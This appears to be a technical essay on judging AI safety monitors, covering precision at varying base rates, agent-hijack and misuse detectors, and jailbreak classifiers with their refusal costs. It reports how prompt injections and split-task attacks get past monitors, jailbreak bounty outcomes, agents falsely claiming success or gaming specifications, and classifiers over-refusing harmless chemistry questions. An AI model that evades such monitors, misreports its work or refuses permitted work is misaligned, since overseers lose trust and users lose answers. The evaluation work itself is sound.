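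A monitor with a higher ratio of catch rate to false positive rate than another has higher precision at every base rate, because both ratios are multiplied by the same prior odds. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) illustrates this with tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. It takes each tool's rates from one test set and calculates its precision at seven base rates, four of which appear here.

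| Model | Catch rate | FPR | Ratio | Precision at 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 2.9% | 10.7% | 39.5% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 5.7 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 35.7% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but each model's precision ranges from nearly useless to fairly good across the columns. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches slightly more attacks than Opus 4.7, but at a 2% base rate its flags are right only a quarter as often. Some smaller open models flagged more than 95% of references, and Kim and colleagues could not distinguish their precision from the base rate.

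Precision depends on the share of invented references a checker catches as well as on its false positive rate. A tool that only checks whether a reference's identifier exists had the lowest false positive rate, 4.3%, but caught just 21.8% of the invented references. At a 2% base rate, its precision was 9.4%, lower than that of both Claude models.

This result lets teams compare monitors without knowing the base rate, but only on precision. The ranking by F1 can change with the base rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 47.6% of invented references and flagged 5.0% of real ones, has a higher F1 than Sonnet 4.6 at a 2% base rate (0.24 against 0.19) but a lower one at 50% (0.62 against 0.88).

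It also assumes that the rates carry over to the new setting, and they often don't. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% when the references were to papers published after its training data ended. The ordering of monitors can change too, because a setting with fewer attacks usually has different benign cases. The two StepShield monitors swapped places on false positives when only the test sessions changed. Kim and colleagues write that the ordering from a benchmark transfers unchanged to any base rate, but this holds mathematically only if each monitor's error rates stay the same.

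### False positives distort the base rate too

The obvious way to find the base rate is to run the monitor on real traffic and count its flags. But the flag rate includes false alarms:

flag rate = T × b + F × (1 − b)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. If 0.1% of views truly break a policy, and the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. The missed violations lower the estimate by only 0.01 percentage points, while the false positives raise it by about 0.1, so false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare.

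The error gets worse if a team then uses the flag rate as the base rate in Bayes' rule. With a true base rate of 0.1%, the selective monitor flags 1.08% of exchanges. A team that took 1.08% as the base rate would calculate a precision of 47%, but the true precision is 7%.

Solving the equation for b gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, named after Rogan and Gladen:

b = (flag rate − F) ÷ (T − F)

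In the running example, the selective monitor flags 1.79% of exchanges, and the formula recovers the true base rate: (0.0179 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 1%. For a monitor that flags everything or flags at random, T equals F and the formula divides by zero, because the share of exchanges flagged doesn't depend on how many are attacks.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of F, the false positive rate. If the selective monitor's F were 1.5% instead of 1%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.37%, and if it were 0.5%, a base rate of 1.6%. Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates on samples drawn the same way as the main one, and suggest applying the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They also treat a sudden rise in violations as suspect until someone has checked the labels.

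A labelled random sample avoids the problem but needs many labels when attacks are rare. Pinterest reduces the number by sampling items with high risk scores more often, then weighting each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection. This kept the estimate unbiased and put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. A team could use its monitor's scores in the same way, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

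### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against catch rate over all thresholds. Its usual summary is average precision, which is roughly the area under the curve. A monitor that scores cases at random has an average precision of about the base rate, so if 1% of test cases are attacks, it gets about 0.01, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) is a standard reference for using these curves on imbalanced data. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) called the precision-recall plot more informative than the ROC plot on such data. Abbasi and colleagues cite both for the point that the ROC curve ignores the base rate and so can't show how false alarms fill an alert queue when attacks are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott and colleagues, 2024)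 questions the general preference for the area under the precision-recall curve.

The two curves contain the same information once the base rate is known, because Bayes' rule converts each point on one into a point on the other. If one monitor has a lower false positive rate than another at every catch rate, it does better on both plots. The single-number summaries can rank two monitors differently only when their ROC curves cross, so the dispute is about which part of the curve should count most.

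Average precision changes with the base rate of the test set, so values from different papers aren't comparable. *Master Your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini and colleagues, 2020) fixes this by recalculating precision at a chosen base rate before averaging. Abbasi and colleagues use this version and call it prevalence-weighted average precision. For each threshold, they multiply the precision at the chosen base rate by the extra share of attacks caught at that threshold, then add up the products. On the same test sessions, their logistic regression scores 0.156 at a 1% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.523 at 10%.

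The weighted version still depends heavily on the highest-scoring cases. At a 1% attack rate, one false alarm among the 825 benign sessions counts as much as about 100 of the 831 attacks. If a single benign session scored higher than all but 100 of the attacks, precision at that point would be about half. This emphasis on the top scores may suit a team with time for only a few alerts, but it means a handful of benign sessions can decide the score.

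The paper's results include a comparison of two detectors where the summaries conflict. One is a simpler logistic regression that uses only general features such as session length, and the other is AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3. Here AlignmentCheck's score is the probability of its verdict, and its threshold is set the same way as for the trained detectors instead of by its own rule.

| Detector | AUROC | Weighted average precision at 2% | Precision at 2%, at the fixed threshold |
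|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler logistic regression | 0.830 | 0.152 | 0.054 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.089 | 0.083 |

The logistic regression has the highest average precision because it ranks the most suspicious sessions better. At the fixed threshold, where both catch between 76% and 80% of attacks, AlignmentCheck is more precise, so a team that chose by average precision would get the worse monitor. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold together, but only the last describes the alerts a team would receive.

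### When low precision is acceptable

A monitor can have low precision and still discriminate well if attacks are rare. Precision therefore means little until it is divided by the base rate, which gives how many times as likely a flagged session is to be an attack as a session picked at random. The main logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues has a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, so its flags are almost four times as likely to be attacks. The StepShield pattern matcher has a slightly higher precision of 0.089, but its base rate is 8.1%, so its flags are only 1.1 times as likely.

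Whether 0.076 is good enough depends on how long each alert takes to check and how much harm an attack could do. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, reading the 203 alerts from 1,000 sessions takes 34 hours and finds about 15 of the 20 attacks, or a little over two hours per attack. Reading 203 random sessions would find about four. Two hours per attack is well spent if a hijacked agent could empty a bank account, but too long if the worst it can do is send a silly email.

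Kim and colleagues make a similar allowance, advising people to choose a monitor by false positive rate when reviewers are short of time, and by catch rate when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm or when people will check every flag anyway. For the second situation they suggest DeepSeek-V3.2, among others. Their own results make that hard to defend, because Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more invented references with less than a quarter of the false positive rate, which makes it the better choice however harmful a miss is. And if misses are harmful enough to justify checking every flag from a monitor that flags everything, people should check every case and don't need the monitor.

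A second check that takes little compute can make up for a first stage's low precision, which is the idea behind two-stage jailbreak classifiers. If the two stages make unrelated errors, their ratios multiply. The logistic regression's ratio is 4, and a second check that confirms 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms has a ratio of 18. At a 2% attack rate, the pair would have a precision of about 0.60 and still catch 69% of attacks. In practice, both stages often flag the same hard negatives, so the gain will usually be smaller.

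The second check also has to cover the flags raised by the first. In StepShield's hybrid monitor, the pattern matcher classifies every step where it has high confidence and passes only the unclear ones to the language model. The language model therefore never reviews the pattern matcher's high-confidence false alarms. The hybrid flagged 44.4% of clean sessions, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone.

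### When nobody knows the base rate

Most of the base rates in this literature are assumptions. The 8.1% in StepShield follows from how many sessions of each kind the researchers generated. *PreAct-Bench* uses 8%, the approximate share of user queries that are malicious, and calls it a proxy, since bad requests from users are not the same as bad behaviour by a model. Abbasi and colleagues go no lower than 1% because of the size of their test set, and successful hijacks may well be rarer.

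The base rate must also be measured in the same unit as the error rates. An audit found invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at a large machine learning conference. Kim and colleagues point out that the share of *references* that are invented must be much lower. If each paper had 40 references and each affected paper had two invented ones, the share would be about 0.05%. Sonnet 4.6's precision would then be about 0.3%, compared with 10.4% at the 2% base rate they call realistic. Submissions may contain more invented references than accepted papers do, and the audit may have missed some, but neither is likely to explain a 40-fold difference. It is easy to make the same mistake with agents, because a team might know how many sessions go wrong but measure false positives per action.

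When the base rate is this uncertain, reporting precision at several base rates is more honest than reporting it at one. Srivastav and colleagues plot precision at base rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, a range that is wide enough for most purposes and requires no extra data. Another option is to report the base rate at which half of a monitor's flags would be right, which is 1 ÷ (1 + T ÷ F). This requires no guess about how common attacks are, and readers can compare it with their own estimate of the attack rate in their traffic.

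| Monitor | Base rate at which half its flags are right |
|---|---|
| Selective monitor in the running example | 1.2% |
| StepShield's language model judge | 5.5% |
| Logistic regression of Abbasi and colleagues | 20% |
| StepShield's pattern matcher | 47% |
| Flags everything | 50% |

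## Reading results for monitors of AI agents

Anyone who knows a monitor's catch rate and false positive rate can calculate its precision at whatever attack rate they expect. Papers on agent monitors often leave out the false positive rate, and few test at a realistic attack rate.

The audit by Abbasi and colleagues covers eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's actions. They found the papers through targeted searches up to September 2026, so the audit isn't a complete survey. Attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the mixed test sets, and no paper varied that share. Only four papers gave a result that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as an AUROC or an ROC curve. In the audit's summary, four papers list a false positive rate, and five others list precision and catch rate but no false positive rate. Of the other two, one measured how often its defence broke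 benign tasks, and one gave no numbers.

A reader can recover a missing false positive rate if the paper gives the share of attacks in the test set, b. The catch rate fixes how many attacks the monitor flagged, and the precision then fixes how many benign cases it must have flagged too:

FPR = catch rate × (b ÷ (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The table applies this to an imaginary detector whose precision and catch rate are both 0.9, at four attack shares from the audit.

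| Share of attacks in the test | False positive rate of the imaginary detector | F1 of the imaginary detector | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 45% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 86.3% | 63% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The same headline numbers describe a fairly selective detector in the top row and a nearly useless one in the bottom row.

Six of the eleven papers report no test on data from a second source. The evaluation of a detector called Trajectory Guard used outside data, but those datasets contained no benign sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them.

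Testing a detector on a second dataset matters because the detector can learn how the first one was made. When Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors trained on synthetic sessions on AgentDojo, every one had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. At its old threshold, the main logistic regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones, which is what random flagging would do. Training on AgentDojo itself raised the text classifier's AUROC to 0.996, but that result is also suspect. Five fixed phrases from the attacks appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions, 94.7% of the sessions where the attack failed and none of the benign ones. A classifier can therefore get a near-perfect score by detecting an attempted attack, whether or not the agent obeyed.

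### AlignmentCheck at its own decision rule

AlignmentCheck needs no training, and it did much better on AgentDojo. At each step, a language model reads the user's request and what the agent has done so far, then judges whether the latest action serves a purpose the user didn't ask for. The model never receives the output of the agent's tools, so it can't simply spot the attacker's text.

Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their test had 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 benign ones. The F1 scores and the precision on the test mix are calculated from their rates.

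| | Llama 3.3 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.5 |
| Hijacked sessions flagged | 90.0% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Benign sessions flagged | 17.3% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Failed attacks flagged | 21.2% | 6.3% | 100% |
| F1 on the test mix | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Precision on the test mix | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Precision at a 2% attack rate | 0.096 | 0.320 | 0.02 |

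The two versions would look interchangeable in a paper that reported only AUROC or F1, and F1 would barely distinguish either from a monitor that flags everything. But in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, the Llama version would raise about 188 alerts and the Claude version about 55, and each would find about 18 of the hijacks.

The 0.320 is rough (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591), and the same monitor's precision was far lower on the synthetic sessions. The AgentDojo set is also not a neutral sample, because Abbasi and colleagues dropped sessions with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 236 of 628 benign sessions but only 70 hijacked ones. The dropped benign sessions might have been easy to clear, in which case the real false positive rate would be lower.

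These results apply to the released prompt, not to LlamaFirewall as a company would deploy it. The full system has a second detector for incoming text, and Meta's default models are different. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may overstate its performance.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

The benchmark from Yang and colleagues always gives a false positive rate beside the miss rate. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one contains misbehaviour, which tests more directly than most designs whether a monitor responds to what the AI did. A monitor that reacts only to the request will treat both responses alike, so its catch rate will equal its false positive rate and its Youden's J, the difference between the two, will be zero.

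The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour. Safety violations include insecure code and harmful answers. Cases of sycophancy and bias come from models that answered a question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it. In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored. Two reviewers had to agree on each of these cases.

Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, most of which cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. This correlation doesn't establish the inherent tension between safety and usefulness that they describe, because the same pattern would appear in a group of equally able monitors with different thresholds, or in a group of random monitors that flag at different rates.

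The results for different prompts are more informative. The table covers four models with two prompts, one that asks only for a yes or no and one that also asks for quoted evidence. J is calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Missed, yes/no | False alarms, yes/no | J | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 0.32 | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
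| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 0.42 | 13% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 0.49 | 7% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 0.31 | 20% | 36% | 0.44 |

Asking for evidence lowered the miss rate of all four models. For the first three, false alarms rose by more than misses fell, so the prompt mostly made them more likely to flag either kind of response. Only Qwen3-14B got better at telling the two kinds apart. Anyone comparing only miss rates would choose Gemini with the evidence prompt, even though it flags more than half of all benign responses.

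Some of those false alarms may have been correct flags. For harmful questions, Yang and colleagues took the benign response from a dataset in which people had picked the better of two answers, and the better answer to a harmful question can still be harmful. But mislabeled responses can't explain all of them, because false alarms were also common on specification gaming, where reviewers had checked the labels.

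The benchmark's main limitation is that the monitors output only yes or no. Each has one operating point per prompt, so nobody can compare two monitors at the same false positive rate.

### Comparing monitors at a 10% ceiling

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports each monitor's catch rate at a false positive rate of at most 10%, so readers can tell a vigilant monitor from one that flags everything. The monitors score an agent's messages from 1 to 10 for suspicion, and a session counts as flagged if any score reaches the threshold. The paper avoids F1 because F1 depends on the base rate.

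The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic sessions and covers two threats. In split tasks, a user spreads a harmful job over several requests that each look innocent. In prompt injection, a harmful instruction arrives in a tool's output. The table compares four prompts on one model, Gemma 4 26B. The last column gives results for sessions that begin like a harmful split task but end with the agent refusing the first harmful step.

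| What the monitor rates | Split tasks caught | Injections caught | Refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78% | 82% | 28% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | No usable threshold (lowest FPR 63%) | 95% |
| The agent's latest action, seen in context | 94% | 99.7% | 47% |
| User and tool text, with worked examples | No usable threshold (lowest FPR 31%) | No usable threshold (lowest FPR 100%) | Not measured |

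The bottom row shows a true flag-everything monitor. On the injection sessions, it gave essentially every benign case its highest score, so any threshold would flag either all of them or nothing. Pramod and colleagues use the term "saturation floor" for the lowest false positive rate a monitor can reach while still flagging anything.

The cause is partly the choice of benign cases. Every benign injection session contains the attacker's instruction, which the agent ignored. A monitor that reads the whole conversation sees the instruction and flags the session, which counts as an error here because the agent did nothing harmful. Monitors handle these sessions much better when they are asked about the agent's latest action.

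A 10% ceiling guarantees little outside the benign set that defined it, as the refusals show. With the same threshold, the monitor that rates the latest action flagged 47% of them. It flagged the harmless-looking preparation before the refusal, never the refusal itself. The monitor that rates the whole conversation often treated the refusal as further evidence of a crime, and gave refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. Gao points out that a team can require every group of benign cases to stay under the ceiling, but the team then needs enough cases in each group to set and test a threshold.

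Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. They gave credit only if the flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the user's overall goal. The monitor that rates the whole conversation caught 96% of split tasks but got credit on at most 17%, while the one that rates the latest action got credit on at most 43%. Early flags accounted for nearly all the lost credit. This timing check helps expose over-flagging, since a monitor that flags the opening message of every session would get almost no credit. But an early flag isn't always a mistake. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues read, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, and only one had no harmful content behind it.

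The published catch rates use thresholds picked on the test cases. This hardly affects the catch rates, but it hides some drift in the false positive rate. When Pramod and colleagues set the threshold on 58 separate benign sessions instead, the monitor that rates the latest action flagged 13% of the benign split-task sessions.

They also found a failure that a false positive ceiling can't reveal. One model, Qwen3.6, used up its token limit on reasoning before giving a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time this happened, and the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. The number of distinct scores also fell, from 303 to 10, so readers can spot this fault without labels if a paper reports that number.

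### What 10% would mean in daily use

A 10% ceiling on false positives is far too loose for a busy system. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions. A 10% false positive rate on just 10 million sessions would produce a million false alarms over the same period, or about 6,700 a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take roughly 140 people working full time.

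Pramod and colleagues describe 10% as the loosest common ceiling at which most of the benchmark's monitors have a usable threshold. At a 2% ceiling, five of the six combinations of their three core prompts and two threats on Gemma had no usable threshold. The 10% results are therefore good for comparing prompts, but they are little evidence of whether any of these monitors is ready to deploy.

OpenAI's low flag rate doesn't show that its monitor works either, because a monitor that never flags has an even lower one. The better evidence is that it flagged every incident employees had reported separately, though this covers only incidents somebody noticed.

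People also cite high flag rates as evidence that a monitor works. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one team's coding sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that number. At the false positive rate of 0.4% per action that Anthropic measured in March, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if errors are independent. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many should have been blocked.

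A catch rate for the same classifier would help, but it depends on the attacks used to measure it. The blog gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's March tests, reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft and 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had really attempted.

### Review budgets

A team that knows how many cases it can read may find it easier to fix that number than a false positive rate. It ranks all the cases by score and reads that many from the top. The catch rate is then the share of all harmful cases that are among those it reads. AI control researchers also evaluate monitors at a limited review budget.

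This rule gives no advantage to a monitor that flags everything. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 exchanges are harmful. Suppose reviewers have time to read 200. If every exchange has the same score, the ranking is arbitrary, and reviewers will find about 2 harmful exchanges, just as they would without a monitor. The selective monitor flags 179 exchanges, so reviewers can read all of them and find 80 harmful ones.

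Evaluations that rank cases by a monitor's score have to break ties at random. Many sorting programs leave tied cases in their original order, so if the test file lists the harmful cases first, a monitor that gives every case the same score will appear to find them all.

A review budget limits all flags, while a false positive budget limits only flags on benign cases. The two are almost the same when attacks are rare. They differ more in a test set full of attacks, where flags on harmful cases alone can use up the review budget. If reviewers read a share r of all cases and a share b are harmful, even a perfect monitor can't catch more than r ÷ b of the harmful cases.

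*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines customer-service agents that tell the user a job is done when the database shows it isn't, which the paper calls false success. It compares a small classifier based on words and word pairs with language models that judged whether the agent had finished the task. With 10% of sessions flagged for review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%.

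The two numbers come from different test sets. The reported precision and catch rates imply that about 7% of the classifier's sessions were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of sessions would have found only 22% of the false successes. The last column below shows the judge's estimated results at 7%, calculated by converting its results at 10% and 20% flag rates into catch and false positive rates and interpolating between them.

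| At a 10% flag rate | Classifier | Judge, as reported | Judge, at the classifier's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions that are false successes | 7% | 45% | 7% |
| Found by giving every session the same score | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Found by a perfect monitor | 100% | 22% | 100% |
| Found by this monitor | 72% | 13% | about 16% |
| Precision | 50% | 58% | about 11% |

So the classifier was much better, even though the reported comparison was unfair to the judge. The correction changes the precision more than the catch rate. The judge's reported flags were right slightly more often than the classifier's, but on the same traffic they would probably be right about a fifth as often. This estimate is rough because 10% of the judge's test set is only about 20 sessions.

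The judges did badly because they tended to treat confident closing messages as true. The classifier's weakness is that it learns the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, and vice versa, its average AUROC was only 0.665. It also only had to separate false successes from real ones, whereas a live queue would include agents that had admitted failure.

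## Reading results for jailbreak defences

When a monitor guards a chatbot, a flag usually blocks the reply immediately, without human review, so the user gets a refusal when the flag is a false alarm. Any claim about how well such a defence resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) should therefore come with a refusal rate.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good case to follow because the company has published refusal rates for several versions. The classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples, which another model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens the user's prompt. Another scores the reply as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested three versions:

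| Version | Forbidden subject | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | People attacking it for over 3,000 hours |
| Improved | The same | About 1.74% | Recorded attacks on the prototype |
| Improved, narrower | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Synthetic attacks |

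### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

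A system that refused every message would have blocked at least as many attacks as the prototype, however long the test lasted. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the prototype's false positive rate was also close to 44%. Even if it blocked every attack, it was only about 2.3 times as likely to block an attack as an ordinary conversation (1 ÷ 0.44).

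Other results in the paper show that the prototype did distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the model gave harmful answers about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% of the time with them. Refusing a random 44% of prompts would have reduced the rate only to about 7.8%. Participants could also have easily got past random refusals by asking again.

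The 3,000 hours are good evidence that very strict classifiers can hold off a large group of motivated people, but not that a chatbot people would want to use can do the same. Sharma and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the 44%, and they call the refusal rates "impractically high" in their discussion of limitations. But the abstract omits the 44% and mentions the 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point rise a few lines apart, so a hurried reader could easily take them for results on the same system.

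The improved version with the same forbidden subjects refused only about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against it than against the prototype. Most of the prototype's refusals were therefore probably not needed to stop those attacks. But, as Sharma and colleagues also caution, the participants had designed the attacks for the prototype, and people who could probe the new version might have found different weaknesses.

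In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post about the test, reports that 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them whether each answer was detailed enough, so readers can't conclude from these results that fewer refusals made the system easier to break. The post also gives no refusal rate for this system, so readers can't tell how strict it was.

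### Choosing thresholds under three ceilings

The chemical weapons version had one threshold for prompts and another for replies. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying under three ceilings:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
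- a false positive rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 points more refusals than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, the set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

A classifier that recognises harmless text more reliably can use lower thresholds and still stay under the ceilings. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably why adding synthetic examples of harmless content to the training data improved robustness by more than 40%.

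With these thresholds, the guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues may have used the same attempts to set the thresholds, but with only two thresholds to choose, this would barely inflate the result. They also checked whether the system cut replies off early enough. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the text a user would have seen before the cut was already harmful.

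On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, but the published error bars treat the two refusal rates separately. If both systems handled the same conversations, and the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, the 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.59 points, which excludes zero. A service with a million conversations a day would then refuse about 2,300 to 5,900 more of them.

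### The cost on chemistry questions

The 0.38-point figure is an average over conversations of all kinds, and few of them are about chemistry. The same classifiers have a much higher figure on chemistry alone.

| Test set | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4 points more refusals |
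| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% flagged |

The exam questions are all harmless, so every flag counted in the last two rows is a false positive. A chemist who asked questions like those in GPQA would lose about one answer in four. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer exam questions at the same robustness, and expect the problem to shrink as classifiers improve.

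False positives were still a problem in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 that triggered the model's safeguards. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Safeguards that blocked about 40% of the questions would cause a fall of that size if each blocked question counted as wrong. The same month, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. The model returned in July with another new classifier, and Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned that it might also produce false positives.

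### Why a first stage can flag too much

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage successor. A probe reads the guarded model's activations during every exchange and escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block those exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then ran the final system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it scored live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

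At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so more than 99% of escalations would end without a flag. If the probe had blocked exchanges by itself at that threshold, users would have lost about one reply in 18, which is too many to be acceptable.

Like the fast filter in auto mode, the probe can afford to be this suspicious because its two kinds of error have very different costs. If it misses an attack, the second stage never gets a chance to catch it. If it escalates a harmless exchange, the second stage can clear it, and the user gets the reply as usual. The only cost is computation:

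cost per exchange = cost of the first stage + share escalated × cost of the second stage

In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that version used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final system's probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the system uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

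A first stage that escalated everything would not harm users, but it would save no computation. The escalation rate shows how close a first stage is to doing this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a first stage that checks only whether the content is about biology. Flagging a whole subject would be a serious fault in a classifier that blocked replies, but it is a reasonable way to choose exchanges for a closer check.

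The two stages also make partly different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, even with its threshold at 0.1% on WildChat, so chemists and biologists probably account for more than their share of the escalations.

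People who attacked the final system made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Heavy refusals could explain the prototype's result but not this one, because the final system's flag rate was 0.05%.

The evidence that the final system is more robust than earlier ones is weaker. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' reimplementation of the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, but there is about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. The bounty rules and half of the questions also changed between the tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed considerable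 effort and automated tools.

### Refusal rate, rise in refusals and false positive rate

Published figures on refusals can measure different things. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and the model refuses 300 by itself. A classifier flags 50, of which 10 are harmful. The model would have refused 20 of those 50 anyway.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
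| Refusal rate on all traffic, whole system | (300 + 50 − 20) ÷ 10,000 | 3.3% |
| Refusal rate on all traffic, classifier alone (its flag rate) | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Rise over the unguarded model | (50 − 20) ÷ 10,000 | 0.3 points |
| False positive rate | 40 benign flags ÷ 9,980 benign conversations | 0.4% |

Only the false positive rate requires knowing which conversations are harmless. The rise in refusals can't exceed the classifier's flag rate, because the classifier adds a refusal only when it flags something.

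The 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues is the increase in refusals over the unguarded model, but Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a refusal rate and then give 0.073% for their reimplementation of the same two-classifier design. Readers might therefore think that one of the numbers is wrong or that the design became five times better.

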